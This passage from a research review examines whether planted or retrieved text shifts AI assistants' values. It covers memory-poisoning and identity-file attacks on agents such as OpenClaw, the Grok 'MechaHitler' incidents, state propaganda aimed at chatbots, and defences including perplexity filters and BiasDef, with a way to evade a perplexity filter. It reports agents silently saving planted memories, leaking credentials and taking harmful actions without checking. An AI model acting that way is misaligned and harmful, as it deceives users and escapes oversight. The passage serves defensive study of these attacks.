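Geng and colleagues then tested whether the shift depended on what the texts said about each survey topic. For ten topics, they masked the sentences closest in meaning to the topic and had the models read the rest. With 200 sentences masked, Grok still changed 90 per cent of its answers after conservative texts, the same as with none masked. DeepSeek-V3.1's rate dropped from 16.7 to 6.7 per cent, though with three texts and ten topics this may be a difference of only three answers. They conclude that the general framing of the text matters more than specific information about the topic. But when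 Grok read only the ten most relevant sentences, it still changed 77 per cent of its answers, so a short piece of relevant text produced most of the shift.

The masked texts suggest that a stance can spread beyond the sentences that express it. Political opinions tend to go together, so a model that recognises a conservative author can guess the author's view on guns from a chapter about taxes. *Persona Perspectives* (2026) found a similar pattern inside models given a political persona by their system prompt. When the researchers altered a model's internal activity to shift one opinion, others shifted too, and which ones shifted depended on the persona. Differences in how the liberal and conservative personas' opinions were arranged internally predicted the differences in this spillover, with a correlation of 0.69 across 1,056 pairs.

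The models' internal representations of truth and morality held up much better on uncontroversial statements, staying largely intact under both personas. The one clear exception was a truth test on which accuracy fell from 97 to 88 per cent. If planted documents work in a similar way, articles against extended warranties might make an assistant more sceptical of travel insurance, which is a related matter of opinion, but would probably not change its advice on smoke alarms.

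Salari and colleagues cite 2024 research by Chen and colleagues in which training a model on a modest number of ideologically charged examples also changed its position on unrelated subjects. The outsider, however, can influence the assistant only through retrieved passages, and five passages contain far less text than a book. In this respect the help assistant is closer to the models in another of Geng and colleagues' tests, which researched the topics on the web and kept mostly short excerpts and summaries. In that test, GPT-5 changed its stated position on only 1.7 per cent of the questions, and Grok on 10.8 per cent.

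Yang and colleagues' documents cover both sides of 42 topics, so they would suit a direct test of whether slanted documents on some topics shift a model's answers on others. A researcher could give a model one-sided documents that share an outlook on a few topics, then switch off the search step and ask about the remaining topics. The researcher could compare those answers with the model's answers after a balanced set of documents of the same length.

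## Whether a shift lasts: long sessions, repositories and memory

In a simple RAG system, switching off the search step would end most of the attack at once, because the software fetches new passages for each question and drops the old ones after the answer. Planted text has a longer effect only if the software keeps it, or keeps something the model wrote under its influence.

### Where the text can stay

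Suppose a customer of the help company asks about moving the program to a new laptop, and the assistant reads a planted conversation and gives a scornful reply. Even if the software then discards the planted conversation, the reply stays in the conversation with the customer as a genuine assistant message, which the attacker could not write directly. This may be of limited help to the attacker. In Liu and colleagues' tests, Gemini rarely continued reckless advice from its own earlier messages unless the user asked it to.

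Agents that call a search tool often keep the results in the conversation, so the passage may still be there when the customer asks about something else. When the context fills up, the software usually compacts the conversation by replacing the older messages with a model-written summary. A summary of this support session would probably record the new laptop and leave out the sneering. It might also record, falsely, that the customer doesn't want backups.

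The planted text can affect a later session only if it is stored outside the conversation. The planted articles are already stored in the company's collection, where they can affect new customers until somebody deletes them. But each new session starts with the assistant's normal persona, so the articles have to shift it again every time. An agent's saved memories and the files it reads at the start of every session could make a shift last longer.

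### What real coding sessions do to an assistant's manner

The most detailed evidence on long sessions comes from a study without an attacker. In *ContextEcho*, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) collected 57 sessions that 29 people had recorded while working with the coding agents Claude Code and Codex CLI. The longest has 2,484 user messages, and 42 of them include at least one compaction.

Questioning an agent mid-session would alter the rest of the session, so the researchers copied the context at a chosen point, asked the copy one unrelated question and then discarded it. The 25 questions included what the model's favourite book was and whether it and the user were friends. The main measure used five questions about coding, including one about the model's favourite programming language. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored each answer from 0 to 3. An answer that disclaimed personal preferences, as the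 default assistant does, scored 3, and one that simply declared a love of Python scored 0.

Any long context might change the answers, so the researchers asked the same questions after meaningless filler with the same number of characters and the same pattern of turns. The drift gap at point *t* is the average difference between the two scores over the set of questions *Q*:

$$\Delta(t) = \frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{q \in Q}\left[J_{\text{filler}}(t,q) - J_{\text{real}}(t,q)\right]$$

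A positive gap means the real session moved the model away from its default manner. The researchers measured 23 models on one session of 1,242 user messages, testing nearly all the models at 12 points. The gap was at least 0.30 for 17 of the 23. The table shows some models from across the range.

| Model | Score after filler | Score after the real session | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2.23 | 1.40 | 0.83 |
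| GPT-5-mini | 2.63 | 1.98 | 0.65 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.73 | 1.35 | 0.38 |
| Mistral Small | 2.75 | 2.48 | 0.27 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 2.62 | 2.65 | −0.03 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.88 | 0.93 | −0.05 |

A small gap doesn't always mean that a model kept its default manner. Opus 4.1 scored below 1 even after the filler, so its score couldn't fall much further.

Across all 57 sessions, the gap was slightly smaller late in a session than early on, so the drift did not build up slowly. Claude Sonnet 4.5 already had a gap of 0.68 after the first step, but Sonnet 4.6 had almost none at step 5 and 0.68 at step 25.

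Compaction did not reliably reset the drift. Across 169 compactions, the gap changed by −0.03 on average, within the ±0.08 range that the researchers had set beforehand as too small to matter. In the main session, however, they took the later measurement 100 steps after each compaction. The gap can appear within 25 steps, so it could have vanished and returned in that time. The result is therefore weak evidence about whether a summary would preserve a persona that came from one planted passage.

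The models' tone and stated preferences shifted, but none of the changes involved harmful advice. In six models that drifted, the average gap was about 0.6 for questions about coding or the model's relationship with the user, but only 0.09 for questions such as "What is your name?". Questions about sums and capital cities showed no gap in 21 of 22 models. The shift had some practical drawbacks, because several models wrote far longer replies when asked for a single command, and the older Claude models often broke the instruction to add nothing else.

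An attacker could not have steered this drift either, because the particular history in the session hardly mattered. Ding and colleagues replaced the real session with a shuffled one, and then with a session from unrelated work, and got almost the same drift each time. An attacker who wants an assistant to despise caution needs the content of the planted text to determine the outcome. The style of a transcript might matter, since Claude Code sessions caused about twice as much drift as Codex sessions in the same model, but the two sets of sessions may differ in other ways.

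The size of the effect also depends on the judge. For Claude Sonnet 5 on all 57 sessions, the main judge's average gap was 0.165, while the averages from five judges ranged from −0.116 to 0.166. The judges agreed on which models drifted most. Among models the researchers added in September 2026, Claude Opus 5 had a gap of 1.20, Claude Fable 5.1 had 0.16 and GPT-6 had 0.01, so newer models are not always steadier.

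### A reminder that restores the default manner

Ding and colleagues could restore the default manner by inserting an exchange of about 78 tokens once before the question. In it, a user message reminds the model that it is an AI without aesthetic preferences or opinions about the user, and a second asks for a bare one-line command. A scripted assistant reply follows each message. To test whether the content mattered, the researchers compared this exchange with placebo exchanges of the same structure on unrelated topics, using Claude Sonnet 5 in ten sessions.

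| Text inserted before the question | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 1.54 |
| Placebo about headings for notes | 1.90 |
| Placebo about unit conversions | 2.00 |
| Placebo about short numbered lists | 2.16 |
| Reminder exchange | 2.91 |
| The reminder's instructions given twice, without the example | 2.99 |

The placebos produced between a quarter and almost half of the improvement, so part of the effect comes from any brief, orderly exchange. The rest comes from the reminder's content, which nearly gives the model the answer. A model just told that it has no preferences will naturally repeat this when asked for its favourite language. On tasks with strict output formats, where the reminder gave no such help, accuracy was about the same with the reminder (90.2 per cent) as with a placebo (89.4 per cent), compared with 82.1 per cent with nothing inserted.

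The help company could similarly repeat its request for careful advice during long sessions, though Ding and colleagues did not test the reminder against planted text. This may not fully solve the problem. In *Prompting Against Persona Drift*, Leins, Haase and colleagues (2026) had models play a student with ADHD in 1,200 conversations of 28 turns, and the models tended to drift out of the part. Short reminders reduced the drift by 22 to 27 per cent, repeating the whole description by 35 to 38 per cent, and corrections written for the specific lapse by 87 per cent.

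That result is also discouraging for an attacker. The student's character faded within 28 turns even though it was in the system prompt throughout. A character the model picked up from only one retrieved passage would probably fade faster.

### Agents that become less careful as memories pile up

Many agents save notes at the end of a session and read some of them before later tasks. Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Remembering More, Risking More*, tested whether harmless notes alone make an agent less safe. Every 200 interactions, they froze an office assistant's memory and gave the assistant the same 40 requests. They also ran each request without any memory, and attributed an unsafe response to the memory only if the response without memory was safe and the unsafe content could have come from the notes.

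Such failures generally became more common as memories accumulated. In two invented offices, the failure rate reached 30 to 50 per cent for designs that search widely through old notes, and often stayed between 10 and 20 per cent for a design that keeps only recent notes. These rates are high partly because the researchers chose requests that had caused trouble in a pilot run. Shuffling the history did not remove the increase.

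Summaries introduced errors of their own, such as turning private facts into general rules. In one case, two departing employees had received payments of £15,000 and £25,000. A summariser combined these into a range for all European staff, though nobody had written such a rule, and the assistant then promised a third employee £20,000.

The researchers also tested OpenClaw, a widely used personal agent that runs on its owner's computer, and a similar agent. They filled the agents' memory with up to 20,000 tokens of routine developer notes before giving them 20 tasks. The agents exposed passwords and other credentials more often as the notes grew, in all seven combinations of model and software. Al-Tawaha and colleagues suggest that the notes drew attention away from safety instructions and made handling credentials look normal. The tests did not measure whether the agents' judgement on other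 subjects also changed.

### Memories that an attacker writes

An attacker's text can affect a later session through memory only if the agent saves it, the software retrieves it in that session, and the model acts on it. Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026) measured each step in *Hidden in Memory*. They planted text in ordinary documents that prompted the assistant to save an invented fact about its user, such as a favourite brand or a political opinion. When the model managed its own memory, GPT-5.5 saved the fact in 99.8 per cent of attempts and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 64.2 per cent. The live ChatGPT and Claude websites each saved it in 24 of 25 attempts.

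The saved facts then mattered almost only for related questions. The software retrieved them for 90 to 95 per cent of those and for 3 to 8 per cent of unrelated ones. Once a false memory was in the context, it influenced 42 to 85 per cent of conversations on related subjects and 0 to 6 per cent of the others. Multiplying the three rates for Sonnet 4.6 gives

$$0.642 \times 0.91 \times 0.69 \approx 0.40$$

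for related questions, and

$$0.642 \times 0.06 \times 0.02 \approx 0.0008$$

for unrelated ones. Some assistants, including ChatGPT, put every saved memory into the context, which removes the middle factor. The chance of an effect on an unrelated question would still be only about 1.3 per cent.

These memories therefore fail the test for a value shift, because they cause something closer to a lasting stance shift and the attacker needs a command to get them saved. But the invented facts concerned products, politics and personal details. A false note about how the user likes to be spoken to would be relevant to any question, and the assistant would have reason to treat it as the user's own wish. Pulipaka and colleagues did not report a separate test of such notes.

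Personal agents that read email have the same weakness. In *When Claws Remember but Do Not Tell*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) used a single email to plant a false fact or preference in the memory of OpenClaw and a similar agent. In most of their test cases, the agent saved it without telling the user and acted on it in a later session. Here too, the email carried hidden instructions and the memory was about a particular matter.

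How long a planted memory lasts depends heavily on how the software stores it. In *MemoryDojo*, Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) added one malicious instruction to a tool result in the first session and tracked it through five memory systems. The table shows results for tasks in the same area of work, such as banking or travel. The last column shows results when the researchers tuned the instruction to each memory system.

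| Memory system | Runs that saved the instruction | Later tasks that retrieved it | Later tasks that carried it out | The same, with tuned text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 98.9% | 89.8% | 21.0% | 44.0% |
| Memora | 97.9% | 86.2% | 20.4% | 29.8% |
| Letta | 98.9% | 64.9% | 15.3% | 46.3% |
| Mem0 | 60.8% | 56.7% | 7.9% | 21.0% |
| Graphiti | 98.4% | 33.4% | 7.8% | 9.3% |

Mem0 saved the instruction least often, possibly because it extracts facts from a session instead of keeping the text. Such a system should be even less likely to save a planted character than an instruction. If an assistant laughs at a customer who asks about backups, the system might keep only the fact that the customer asked about them.

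The instruction also spread. In 18 to 40 per cent of the later tasks in which the agent retrieved it, at least one copy came from a note the agent had written or changed after the first session. An agent could in principle reinforce a persona in this way, if it saved its own scornful replies and later read them as a record of how it behaves.

Yang and colleagues found that the effect weakened outside the area of work the instruction was written for. It weakened further when the memory already held about 50 ordinary conversations, with agents following the instruction in 0 to 5.3 per cent of later tasks. Without those conversations, Letta still followed the instruction about 15 per cent of the time after more than 30 sessions, because it supplies a core memory every time, but its rate fell to zero when they were present. A new user's agent is therefore an easier target than one with a long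 history.

Other attacks make planted memories harder to remove. *MemPoison* (2026) reports that its planted memories kept working through up to 40 rounds of harmless conversation while the software merged, updated and deleted notes. The merging did more damage to the agent's ordinary knowledge than to the planted memories, with accuracy on ordinary knowledge falling from 93 to 81 per cent. The planted memories are stored commands, since they took effect only when triggered.

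Two kinds of planted memory come closer to influencing an agent without commands. MemMorph, an attack described in *DriftGuard* (2026), disguises its records as technical facts to change which tool an agent picks. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that three such records succeeded up to 85.9 per cent of the time, a large effect on one narrow choice. MemoryGraft, in which Srivastava and He planted false records of successful work, relies on agents' tendency to copy what worked before. Genuine records may offer some protection against it, since *The Envelope Layer* (2026) reports that when stored experiences conflicted, the model stopped reusing either one.

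### Files that tell the agent who it is

OpenClaw keeps its agent's character in plain text files. *Your Agent, Their Asset* (Wang, Tu and colleagues, 2026) lists SOUL.md and IDENTITY.md among the files for persona and values, AGENTS.md for working rules, and USER.md for what the agent knows about its owner. OpenClaw loads these files at the start of every session, and the agent can edit them as it learns.

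Such a file would remove most of the obstacles for an attacker who wants a value shift. Like a coding agent's instruction file, it needs no search step, and it survives compaction because the software rereads the original each time. The application also supplies the continuation cue by presenting the text as a description of the agent. Liu and colleagues found that such a description can be enough to misalign Gemini, even without examples. The attacker still has to get the text into the file, either with a command that persuades the agent to write it or through direct access.

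Wang and colleagues ran the OpenClaw agent with real email, payment and file access, and asked it to change its own identity files. Four models accepted between 65 and 96 per cent of the planted edits. In a later session, the researchers gave the agent a prompt that could lead to one of 12 harmful actions, such as sending a refund or deleting data. It carried out the action without checking in 24.6 per cent of cases when its files were clean, 64.3 per cent after identity edits and 74.4 per cent after false entries in its memory file.

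These are also triggered actions. The edits were narrow, such as making an attacker's address look like a trusted destination, and the researchers did not test whether they changed the agent's manner or its advice on other subjects. *Taming OpenClaw* (2026) describes a similar case in which an attacker adds an invented rule to the memory file and the agent keeps applying it in later sessions.

One of Wang and colleagues' defence tests is better evidence that such a file can change conduct generally. They added broad safety principles to AGENTS.md, such as confirming before acting on outside systems. With no attack under way, Claude Sonnet 4.5 then took the harmful action in 8 of 60 runs (13.3 per cent) instead of 16 (26.7 per cent). The estimate is rough because there were so few runs. Still, the principles affected several kinds of task, and an attacker's general statement against taking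 care might do the same. That statement would be a written rule, though, so a filter could look for it.

Example conversations in an instruction file would be harder to recognise as an attack. In a shared code repository, they would reach the agents of everyone who works on the project and last until somebody reverted the change. But a page of conversations in which an assistant mocks people who test their code would look odd among the build commands.

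## Attempts and accidents on the live web

Researchers know exactly which text a model read in a laboratory test, but outsiders looking at the live web usually see only the answer and perhaps its citations, so they can rarely tell what caused a change. The table sorts the main public cases by what changed and whether anyone intended it.

| Case | What changed | Intended? |
|---|---|---|
| Grok posts antisemitic remarks, July 2025 | Tone and judgements, in replies on X | No, by the developer's account |
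| Grok gives its surname as "Hitler", July 2025 | Stated identity | No sign of it |
| Assistants cite Russian state sources on Latvia's election, 2026 | Sources cited; effect on stance unknown | Disputed |
| Google's and Microsoft's AI tools repeat claims from a fake video, October 2026 | A fact | Yes, though perhaps aimed at voters rather than at AI |
| Israeli-funded websites for chatbots, 2025–2026 | Sources cited; effect on stance unknown | Yes |

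None of these is a deliberate attempt to change an assistant's general values.

### How Grok came to call itself Hitler

The case closest to a value shift involves Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI. Grok had two separate faults within a week that are easy to confuse.

The earlier fault lay in Grok's instructions. On 8 July 2025, Grok's account on the social network X posted antisemitic remarks and called itself "MechaHitler". Michigan Public's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) linked this to a weekend update of the system prompt, which told Grok not to shy away from "politically incorrect" claims if they were well substantiated. xAI removed that line on 8 July. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* quotes xAI's later explanation that a software change late on 7 July had brought back old instructions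 for 16 hours. According to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"*, an outdated instruction led Grok to mirror the tone and context of posts on X, even extremist ones.

By that account, the posts contained a bad pattern, and the operator's own instruction gave Grok a reason to continue it. Liu and colleagues needed the same combination to misalign Gemini. But Grok was copying the tone of posts it was replying to, so the episode doesn't show that the tone would have carried over to other subjects.

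The later fault involved a web search. On 13 July, Riley Goodside posted that Grok 4 Heavy, a version costing $300 a month, answered only "Hitler" when asked its surname (Tech Edition, *Grok chatbot now barred from referencing Elon Musk or calling itself Hitler*). Two days later, xAI said in a statement reproduced by Willison (2025) that Grok has no surname, so it searched the internet, and its searches "picked up a viral meme where it called itself 'MechaHitler.'" This is the company's own account, but a search is the more likely source of the name because five days is very little time to retrain a large model on news coverage.

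The retrieved text changed how Grok described itself, but the reports include no unrelated questions put to the same version, so it is unknown whether anything else changed. A name is weak evidence of a character, as Berczi and colleagues' test with Voldemort showed. The surname question and the text the search returned were both about Grok, so the incident fails the test for a value shift in the same way as a false fact about a warranty would.

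xAI's statement describes another problem that may matter more to an attacker. When a user asked "What do you think?", Grok reasoned that as an AI it had no opinion, then searched for what xAI or Musk had said so that it could align itself with the company. An assistant that looks up its own maker's views whenever someone asks for an opinion spares an attacker some of the work of planting text on every topic. A few pages about what the assistant supposedly believes could then match questions on a wide range of subjects.

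xAI responded by changing Grok's prompts. For questions about Grok's identity, behaviour or preferences, the new text told the model that "third-party sources on the web and X cannot be trusted" and that it should represent the identity it already knew. xAI later added "even when asked". Another new line told Grok to base its answers on independent analysis and not on the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok.

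### Persona hyperstition

*AI Agent Traps*, by Franklin, Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind, calls this kind of loop persona hyperstition. ("Hyperstition" is an older term for a fiction that begins to have real effects as people repeat it.) People describe a model's personality in a certain way, and the description enters the model's input through a prompt or a search. The model then answers in keeping with the description, which gives people more reason to repeat it.

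The paper's main example is hypothetical. If people online often called a bot "RoboStalin" because of its writing style, the bot might later give its surname as Stalin, after either retraining or a web search. The effect of a search, unlike that of retraining, should end once the results leave the context.

Franklin and colleagues rely heavily on analogy. They compare the loop with the philosopher Ian Hacking's account of how people change when others classify them, and with George Soros's theory that investors' beliefs about price movements help to produce them. They also cite earlier work in which esoteric stories about AI surfaced in long conversations with Claude, but that work concerns stories absorbed in training. They ran no experiment, and they write only that the mechanism was "arguably" at work in Grok's case.

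Grok's case fits one turn of the loop fairly well. A faulty prompt produced the posts, people turned them into a meme, a search found the meme, and a different version of Grok repeated the name, which led to more coverage. The distinctive part of the definition is that the behaviour becomes more stable. Nobody knows whether a second turn would have had that effect, because xAI changed the prompts within days.

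Franklin has made a stronger public claim, that every type of trap has "documented proof-of-concept attacks", in a post on X quoted in The Decoder's *Google Deepmind study exposes six traps*. That may be fair for the paper's six broad categories, but for persona hyperstition, one of three techniques in the category about reasoning, the paper documents an accident at most. It puts poisoned demonstrations in another category. The experiments it cites there lowered a model's accuracy, changed its predictions or made it write insecure code, but none tested its values.

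An attacker could still try it on purpose. The outsider at the help company might plant an article describing the company's assistant as blunt and scornful of nervous customers. The article would match questions about the assistant and contain no commands or example conversations. A description of a reckless character in the user's own message was enough to misalign Gemini, but no study covered here tested such a description in a search result. Few customers ask a help assistant about its personality, so the article would seldom be retrieved unless the assistant searched for itself, as Grok did.

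### Russian sources in answers about an election

Organised publishing on political subjects is much easier to find than attempts to give a model a character. The largest measurement of it is *LLM grooming, measured* (Bergmanis-Korāts, Tampere and Fillies, 2026), from a NATO-accredited research centre in Riga. It analysed 18,263 answers that four assistants (Claude, Gemini, OpenAI's search service and Google's AI Overviews) gave around Latvia's parliamentary election of 3 October 2026.

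*AI as a conduit for Russian propaganda* (2026), from Propastop, an Estonian blog that tracks propaganda, describes how researchers asked 54 questions over ten weeks in Latvian, Russian and English. The questions covered matters such as voting rules, candidates, history and minority rights. The researchers then counted the answers that cited at least one source owned or influenced by a hostile state.

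| Language of the question | Cited a source owned or influenced by a hostile state | Cited a state-owned source |
|---|---|---|
| Russian | 34.6% | 17.8% |
| English | 9.8% | 6.6% |
| Latvian | 4.0% | 1.4% |

The wider category depends on the researchers' judgement about influence. Assistants most often cited bb.lv, a Russian-language outlet based in Latvia that the researchers assessed as following Kremlin narratives. Leaving such outlets out halves the Russian figure, but Russian answers still cited state-owned sources almost 13 times as often as Latvian ones, compared with nearly nine times as often for the wider category.

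The assistants also differed. In Russian, 57.5 per cent of Gemini's answers cited sources in the wider category, compared with 41.4 per cent for Claude, 20 per cent for Google's AI Overviews and 16.8 per cent for OpenAI's search service. All four could draw on the same web, so the supply of Russian material can't fully explain the differences. Changes to an assistant's search or filtering can alter what users read faster than any publisher could. Shortly before the election, Claude almost completely stopped using two Russian state outlets, Sputnik Latvia and RIA Novosti, and Propastop suggests that such a change may be the reason.

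The effect of these sources on the answers is less clear. Answers to factual questions were mostly accurate. Claude, for instance, correctly described the Latvian electoral system using Russia's Central Election Commission, although Latvian official pages hold the same information. The risk is greater on contested questions. When the researchers asked whether Latvia discriminates against Russian speakers, hostile sources appeared in up to 80 per cent of answers. Slanted documents can shift answers to such questions in laboratory tests, but citation counts don't show which side an answer took.

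Readers also got little warning. Among answers that cited the most-used hostile state media, only 5.4 per cent identified them as such.

### The dispute over the Pravda network

Some researchers see a deliberate operation behind such citations. The Pravda network is a group of websites in many languages that republish pro-Kremlin material. The French agency Viginum exposed it in February 2024. EUvsDisinfo describes as deliberate manipulation "LLM grooming", the practice of flooding the web with text so that language models will reproduce it. EU DisinfoLab presented research by the American Sunlight Project according to which the network "appears to have mass-seeded" language models. Pulse-Z cites a count by the Institute for Strategic Dialogue of up to 23,000 articles a day from the network, compared with about 6,000 in 2024.

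The volume of material on these sites is evidence of effort, but it doesn't show whether the material has affected AI systems. The intention to influence AI is partly inferred from how little the sites seem to offer human readers. An article from the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2025) asked whether Russia was really grooming AI successfully or whether the public was in the middle of a moral panic.

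The main alternative explanation is the data void, a topic on which legitimate sources have published little. An assistant searching such a topic will find whatever exists, even if no one aimed the text at a machine. Both explanations can be true at once, because a hostile publisher can look for voids and fill them. ISD, the institute that counted the articles, tested ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek in five languages on the war in Ukraine. Almost a fifth of the answers cited sources attributed to the Russian state, and these citations were more common when the question was worded in Russia's favour.

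The Latvian study fits poorly with both explanations. The Pravda network accounted for only 1 per cent of the hostile citations, far behind openly Russian institutions such as the foreign ministry and Sputnik. Citations of hostile sources also did not rise before the election, which Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues take as a sign that the assistants' own search practices mattered more than coordinated interference. The lack of a rise is the weaker evidence, because a network that publishes at full volume all year would not cause one. The 1 per cent share is much harder to reconcile with a successful operation that works through search. It does not show whether the network's articles have entered training data, which the study did not fully investigate.

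But the hostile sources appeared most often on well-documented topics, where a data void should not exist. Perhaps the void depends on the language rather than the topic. If an assistant searches in the language of the question, it may find very different sources in Russian on a subject that Latvian sources cover thoroughly, because the Russian state has published for Russian speakers abroad for decades. A parallel study of Sweden's election fits this reading. Hostile sources appeared in 20.9 per cent of answers in Russian, 0.1 per cent in Swedish, and under 1 per cent in Arabic and Somali, so the problem was not minority languages in general.

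### Websites written for chatbots

In the Israeli case, the intention is written in a contract. Brad Parscale, who managed Donald Trump's 2020 campaign, runs a consultancy called Clock Tower X that works for the Israeli government. American law requires such firms to file their contracts with the Department of Justice. The Washington Examiner's *Israel funds front websites* quotes the August 2025 contract, which pays for websites and content "to deliver [generative pre-trained transformer] framing results on GPT conversations". Parscale confirmed to the newspaper that the sites were meant to influence chatbots as well as search engines, and defended them as accurate and openly declared. The newspaper counted 11 sites, each stating that the firm runs it on behalf of the State of Israel.

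According to Axios' *Trump alum helps Israel mount AI influence campaign* (2026), Parscale's team built an imitation AI platform and tested which pages it picked up. Text with solid sources, a factual tone and a tight structure did best. Scott Stouffer, whose company Market Brew did the technical work, told Axios that nobody can persuade AI systems directly, and that the aim was to make the client's facts "eligible to be part of" the conversation. The plan was to meet the retrieval condition and rely on the retrieved content to influence the AI's answers.

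Reports conflict on whether chatbots used the sites. In March 2026, the Washington Examiner could not get ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude to cite any of them. In April, Parscale's team said that popular AI systems were using the material but gave no data, and Axios searched ChatGPT with wording from one of the sites and got no citations of them. By the summer, the news site Drop Site had found that many chatbots, especially Microsoft Copilot and Gemini, used the sites' content, according to a summary in Responsible Statecraft's *Israel creates fake think tank in likely attempt to dupe AI chatbots* (2026). Others often cited the sites without identifying them as part of an Israeli operation. The pages may have risen in search rankings, or the reporters may have asked different questions. Responsible Statecraft writes that some chatbots had been "trained" on the sites, but a chatbot that searches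 the web can use a page without being trained on it.

The second project is the Hanover Institute for Public Policy, which looks like an American think tank. An advertising firm called Piro runs it for the Israeli government's advertising agency, as disclosed at the foot of each page. The site published more than 100 reports within weeks of its launch in August 2026. According to The Jerusalem Post, it released over 30 on each of two consecutive days. Most of the titles are questions, which suits a search step that compares passages with users' questions. A copy of the institute's *Do Large Language Models Have Racial Bias?* (2026) in the government's files opens with someone typing a question about a racial or religious group into a chatbot.

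404 Media's *Israel Is Running a Synthetic Think Tank to Influence AI Search Results* found further signs that the intended readers are machines. The site has an llms.txt file, which helps language models read a website, and Piro advertises a service called "AI Story Optimization". 404 Media also submitted the text of three reports to a detection tool, which rated all three as entirely AI-written.

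The sums in press reports may not all be for text aimed at chatbots. Piro's work order for $900,000, attached to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Exhibit A to Registration Statement* (2026), is for a "Digital Storytelling Pilot". Its largest item is $400,000 for video production, and it mentions neither AI nor the institute. According to Communicate Online's *Why is Havas Working On Unethical PR for the Israeli Government?*, Piro's later filings place over a dozen of the institute's articles in a separate $100,000 campaign. Parscale's budget, listed in a filing by Clock Tower X (2026), is much larger at $4.5 million a month from April to October 2026, or $31.5 million in all. The filing describes it as digital advertising for a national campaign against antisemitism, and it is unknown how much of it pays for text aimed at chatbots.

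A government that openly publishes its case is not attacking an assistant, and the assistant may use accurate evidence from it. But it is a problem if the assistant presents the government's case as an independent institute's finding, because the reader is then not told who made the case, which the web page disclosed.

### From citation to adoption

An assistant can cite a page in order to reject its claims. GDI's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) went beyond counting citations and checked how the answers treated the claims. The researchers wrote questions on subjects that Kremlin-aligned sites promote and mainstream outlets barely cover, then collected 128 answers from each of two models on contested or false claims.

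| Model | Answers that repeated the claim | Of those, presented it as true | All answers that presented it as true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 70% | 28% | About 20% |
| Mistral Large | 71% | 48% | About 34% |

The two models repeated the claims equally often, but Mistral adopted them far more often. Mistral's answers also varied when the researchers asked it eight times whether Russia had taken the Ukrainian village of Volnoye. Some stated the claim as fact, some attributed it to the Russian defence ministry with or without a caution, and some reported no evidence for it. The researchers measured the repetition and adoption rates on voids they had sought out, so these rates would overstate the problem for ordinary news questions.

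An assistant can also adopt a claim without citing a source. Claude searched the web in two ways during the test, and only one produced links. GDI then blocked 191 sites in Claude's searches, which cut the number of answers with those sites in their search results from 30 of 34 to one. Claude agreed with the claim in 10 answers in one condition and 13 in the other, so blocking the sites made no visible difference to its conclusions. The sample is small, but the result suggests the claims could reach Claude by other routes.

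A fake video gives clearer evidence of a changed fact than any of the citation counts. On 20 October 2026, the day after early voting began in Texas, this probably AI-generated video falsely accused a Senate nominee of misconduct. The Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility* reports that AI tools from Google and Microsoft repeated the video's falsehoods and that the video was linked to Russia.

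Even if an assistant fully adopted these claims, its character would not change. It would have a false belief about the capture of a village, or a pro-government stance on Gaza. Neither gives a reason to expect worse advice about smoke alarms, and none of these investigations tested for such remote effects. The sponsors also had little reason to seek broader changes. A government that wants better coverage of itself gains nothing from an assistant that sneers at cautious customers, and odd behaviour on other subjects would prompt the developer to look for the cause.

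## Detecting a shift and finding its source

A developer who wants to know why an assistant is behaving oddly can check the planted document, the passages the search step returned, the model's internal activity, or the answers. Checking the documents can stop planted text before any customer sees its effect, but only checking the answers measures the shift itself.

### Marks in the document

Most filters for retrieved text search for features that a planted conversation need not contain, such as commands. One kind of command detector tells a model to repeat a secret word and then shows it the retrieved text. If the model fails to repeat the word, the text probably contained a command that diverted it. Wu and Saxena point out that this kind of detector cannot detect passages without commands.

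A perplexity filter measures how surprising a language model finds a text. For a passage of *n* tokens, where $p(w_i)$ is the probability the model gave to token *i* after reading the ones before it, the perplexity is

$$\exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p(w_i)\right)$$

Perplexity is higher for gibberish than for fluent text. Wu and Saxena report that Topic-FlipRAG's edited documents got past perplexity filters and defences that masked random words or paraphrased the text. A scornful conversation written by a language model would probably be as fluent as the help company's own articles.

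The filter is more likely to catch the string of tuned tokens that an attacker might add to get the conversation retrieved. Suppose each ordinary token contributes 3 to the sum and each tuned token contributes 10. Ten tuned tokens in a passage of 512 raise its perplexity only from about 20 to 23, which no sensible threshold would catch. If the filter scores 20 tokens at a time, a window containing all ten tuned tokens has a perplexity of about 665. An attacker can avoid detection this way by replacing the tuned string with a copy of the customer's question at the top of the passage.

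Fact-checkers need factual claims, and "only nervous people make backups" is a judgement. They already struggle with one-sided articles, which consist of factual claims.

The only sign of a planted conversation is the bad behaviour it shows. The company could have a second model read each new article and flag any in which an assistant mocks customers or gives reckless advice. This would probably catch the 20 scornful articles, along with some legitimate ones that quote bad advice to warn against it. It would be worse at catching articles that only hint at the assistant's character, as content filters were with Kim and colleagues' biographical facts.

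### Outliers in the retrieved set

Planted passages may stand out when software compares them with the others retrieved for the same question. Wu and Saxena built their filter, BiasDef, on this idea. The search step first collects four times as many candidates as it needs, so 20 when k = 5. BiasDef records each candidate's similarity to the question and its polarization score, which measures the side it takes. For every possible cut-off *t* on similarity, the filter compares the scores of the candidates below *t* with the scores of those above it, and it picks the cut-off where the two groups differ most:

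$$\hat{t} = \arg\max_{t}\ \mathrm{KL}\big(q_L(\cdot\,;t)\ \|\ q_R(\cdot\,;t)\big)$$

Here $q_L$ and $q_R$ are the distributions of scores below and above the cut-off. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they differ. BiasDef then discards the passages above the cut-off, which match the question best, on the assumption that an attacker has pushed planted text to the top. It keeps the five best of the rest.

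The table gives results for the Wikipedia questions on which Wu and Saxena tested their attack.

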